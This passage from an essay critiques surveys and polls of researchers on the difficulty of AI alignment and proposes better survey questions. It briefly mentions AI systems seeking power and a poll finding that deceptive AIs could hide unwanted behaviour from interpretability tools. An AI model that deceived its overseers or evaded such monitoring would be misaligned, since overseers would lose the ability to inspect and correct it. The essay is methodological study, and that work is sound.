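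AI Impacts read the 2016 answers as broad support among researchers for "the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments", noting that a third thought the problem at least as valuable to work on as other problems. This overstates support for the conclusions, since nearly two-thirds thought it less valuable.

### What "harder than other problems" leaves out

The difficulty question compares alignment with other problems in AI, and that baseline keeps changing. Someone who thinks AI researchers are solving their other problems quickly can call alignment harder than any of them and still expect a solution well before it matters. A person who thinks every major problem in AI will take a century could call alignment "as hard as other problems" and expect alignment to fail.

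"This problem" could also mean writing down human values, getting a system to adopt the goals its developers specify, or stopping it from acquiring resources. Respondents seem to have had doubts about the danger of AI systems acquiring resources. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Taking actions to attain power was the only trait with a median answer below "even chance".

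All respondents read an excerpt arguing for concern, with no counterargument, before rating the problem. This may have raised the ratings, but it can't explain their rise since 2016, because the excerpt was the same each time.

Another question in the 2023 survey avoids some of these faults. Respondents estimated how likely it was that users of typical state-of-the-art AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. About 61% thought it unlikely or very unlikely, and 20% thought it likely or very likely. Because the question specifies an achievement and a date, the answers don't depend on what respondents think of other problems. But they cover only one part of alignment, and a pessimistic respondent could think the task is hard or expect few people to work on it.

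### Q1 as a measure of difficulty

Q1 of the 2021 survey asked specialists about losses from too little technical safety research. It compared the research humanity will do with an effort of two million researcher-years. An answer is therefore roughly the probability that the work required lies between those two amounts, which is not a direct measure of difficulty.

To see what this leaves out, suppose that every alignment failure drastically reduces the value of the future, that nothing else does, and that developers always use a solution if they have one. The failure rates in this table are invented.

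| Difficulty | Failure with the actual effort | Failure with the vast effort | Answer to Q1 | Answer to Q2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Medium | 30% | 2% | 28% | 30% |
| Hard | 90% | 20% | 70% | 90% |
| Nearly impossible | 99% | 95% | 4% | 99% |

The answer to Q1 rises with difficulty and then falls. Q2 separates an easy problem from a nearly impossible one here only because the example assumes that developers always use the solution. Without that assumption, someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy but expects companies not to use the solution could also give a low answer to Q1 and a high answer to Q2.

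A high answer to Q1 is more informative than a low one. Leaving aside other disasters that research could prevent, someone who answers 70% must think there is at least a 70% chance that alignment is too hard for the effort humanity will make but could be solved with a vast effort. Half of the respondents answered 20% or less, however, and their answers to Q1 alone don't show whether they thought alignment was easy.

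A person's probability of catastrophe also depends on how much alignment research they expect. Two people might agree that alignment needs 50,000 researcher-years. If one expects humanity to do 20,000 before AGI and the other expects 100,000, the first should give a very high probability and the second a very low one.

Respondents imagined different amounts and kinds of research when answering Q1. One who answered 50% was picturing "much better" alignment research rather than an ideal effort by all of civilisation. Another, who answered 60%, might have given a higher number if "technical" research included philosophy and social science. Bensinger had not set out to measure difficulty, and Q1 is better suited to measuring how much people think more research would help.

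### The 2026 forum polls

In June 2026, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward invited readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, to say how far they agreed with a series of statements about alignment itself (*Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*, 2026). The three work for Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings.

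One statement was that robust alignment requires "alignment-relevant intervention during pretraining", the stage in which a model first learns from huge amounts of data. Michael Dickens, an independent researcher, replied that this was the wrong question, because no current approach was likely to work. Brazilek explained that "disagree" was meant to cover both this view and the view that training after pretraining is sufficient. An optimist who thinks existing methods are enough would therefore give the same answer as a pessimist who thinks none of them will work.

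Another commenter, Dawn Drescher, noted that people use "alignment" for very different things. Some mean AI that acts roughly as a well-intentioned person would, while others mean a much more sophisticated design based on decision theory, which Drescher considered very hard to achieve. Tidmarsh replied that "robust alignment" was deliberately vague so that people could include their own views on how hard alignment is. Those views may have affected how people voted, but nobody can infer the views from the results.

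*Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026) is the second round of polls, posted on 30 July. A panel of alignment researchers had already answered most of them in private. One version of the announcement from CaML puts the panel at 15 people, but the published results name 14, including Dickens and Drescher. Forum readers cast 1,444 votes on 15 statements, about 96 per statement.

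The published result most closely related to the difficulty of alignment concerns mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. CaML reports that 84% of forum voters agreed that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. The 14-person panel's average was only +0.4 on a scale from −5 to +5, with a standard deviation of 2.6. The standard error is 2.6/√14 ≈ 0.7, so the panel's average is indistinguishable from neutral. The statement is also only about AIs that are already deceptive, so someone could agree with it and still think alignment is easy if they expect developers to avoid training deceptive systems.

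Most of the other results CaML highlights are about what AI should value and which causes deserve money. For instance, 89% of forum voters thought compassion should be one of the characteristics alignment promotes. The panel leaned towards the view that extra work on s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) matters more than extra work on existential risk, while the forum leaned against it, each by 1.2 points.

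Howie Lempel, a forum reader, objected that the panel was far from typical of alignment researchers because about half of its members worked mainly on animal welfare, digital minds or extreme suffering. CaML accepted this and added a note that most panelists focus on s-risks. A larger and more varied sample is possible, since *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) surveyed about 125 alignment researchers.

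Vasco Grilo, another reader, declined to vote because his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on the definitions. He suggested making each question precise enough for Metaculus, a forecasting website. The scale was also ambiguous. The organisers wanted people to treat their level of agreement as a probability, but CaML concedes that a vote in the middle could mean that the voter had a considered neutral view or had no idea.

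### Questions for a better survey

A better survey would ask the same people about each step. AI Impacts already asks when HLMI will arrive. It could add three questions:

- If HLMI arrives in ten years, what is the chance that researchers will know how to align it by then? What if it arrives in thirty?
- If researchers know how to align it, what is the chance that the leading developers will use their methods?
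- If a widely used system turns out to be misaligned, what is the chance that the damage will be permanent?

Asking about both ten and thirty years would show how much of a respondent's pessimism comes from a lack of time. The survey would also have to define an aligned system, either as one that follows its developers' intentions or as one that has good values.

Difficulty needs its own question, with levels defined by the work required. Respondents could divide 100% probability among four possibilities: companies' ordinary product development is enough; alignment takes about ten times as much safety research as people do now; it takes an effort on the scale of the one in Q1; or even that is not enough. They would then give the chance of failure at each level. Their answers would distinguish someone sure that alignment is moderately hard from someone unsure whether it is easy or hard.

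The list of levels in this format could influence the answers, as the list of scenarios may have done in 2020, so some respondents should get a list with more or fewer levels. Multiplying several steps can also produce a misleadingly low total if people avoid answers close to 100%. Answering 70% for each of four steps gives an overall risk of 24%, while answering 90% gives 66%. A random half of the respondents could therefore estimate the overall risk first, and all respondents could see the product of their own answers and revise them.

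AI Impacts splits most of its questions among different respondents, but it couldn't do that with these, because the product is meaningful only if the same person estimates every step. It could instead give the full set to a few hundred randomly chosen respondents and ask them few of the other questions.
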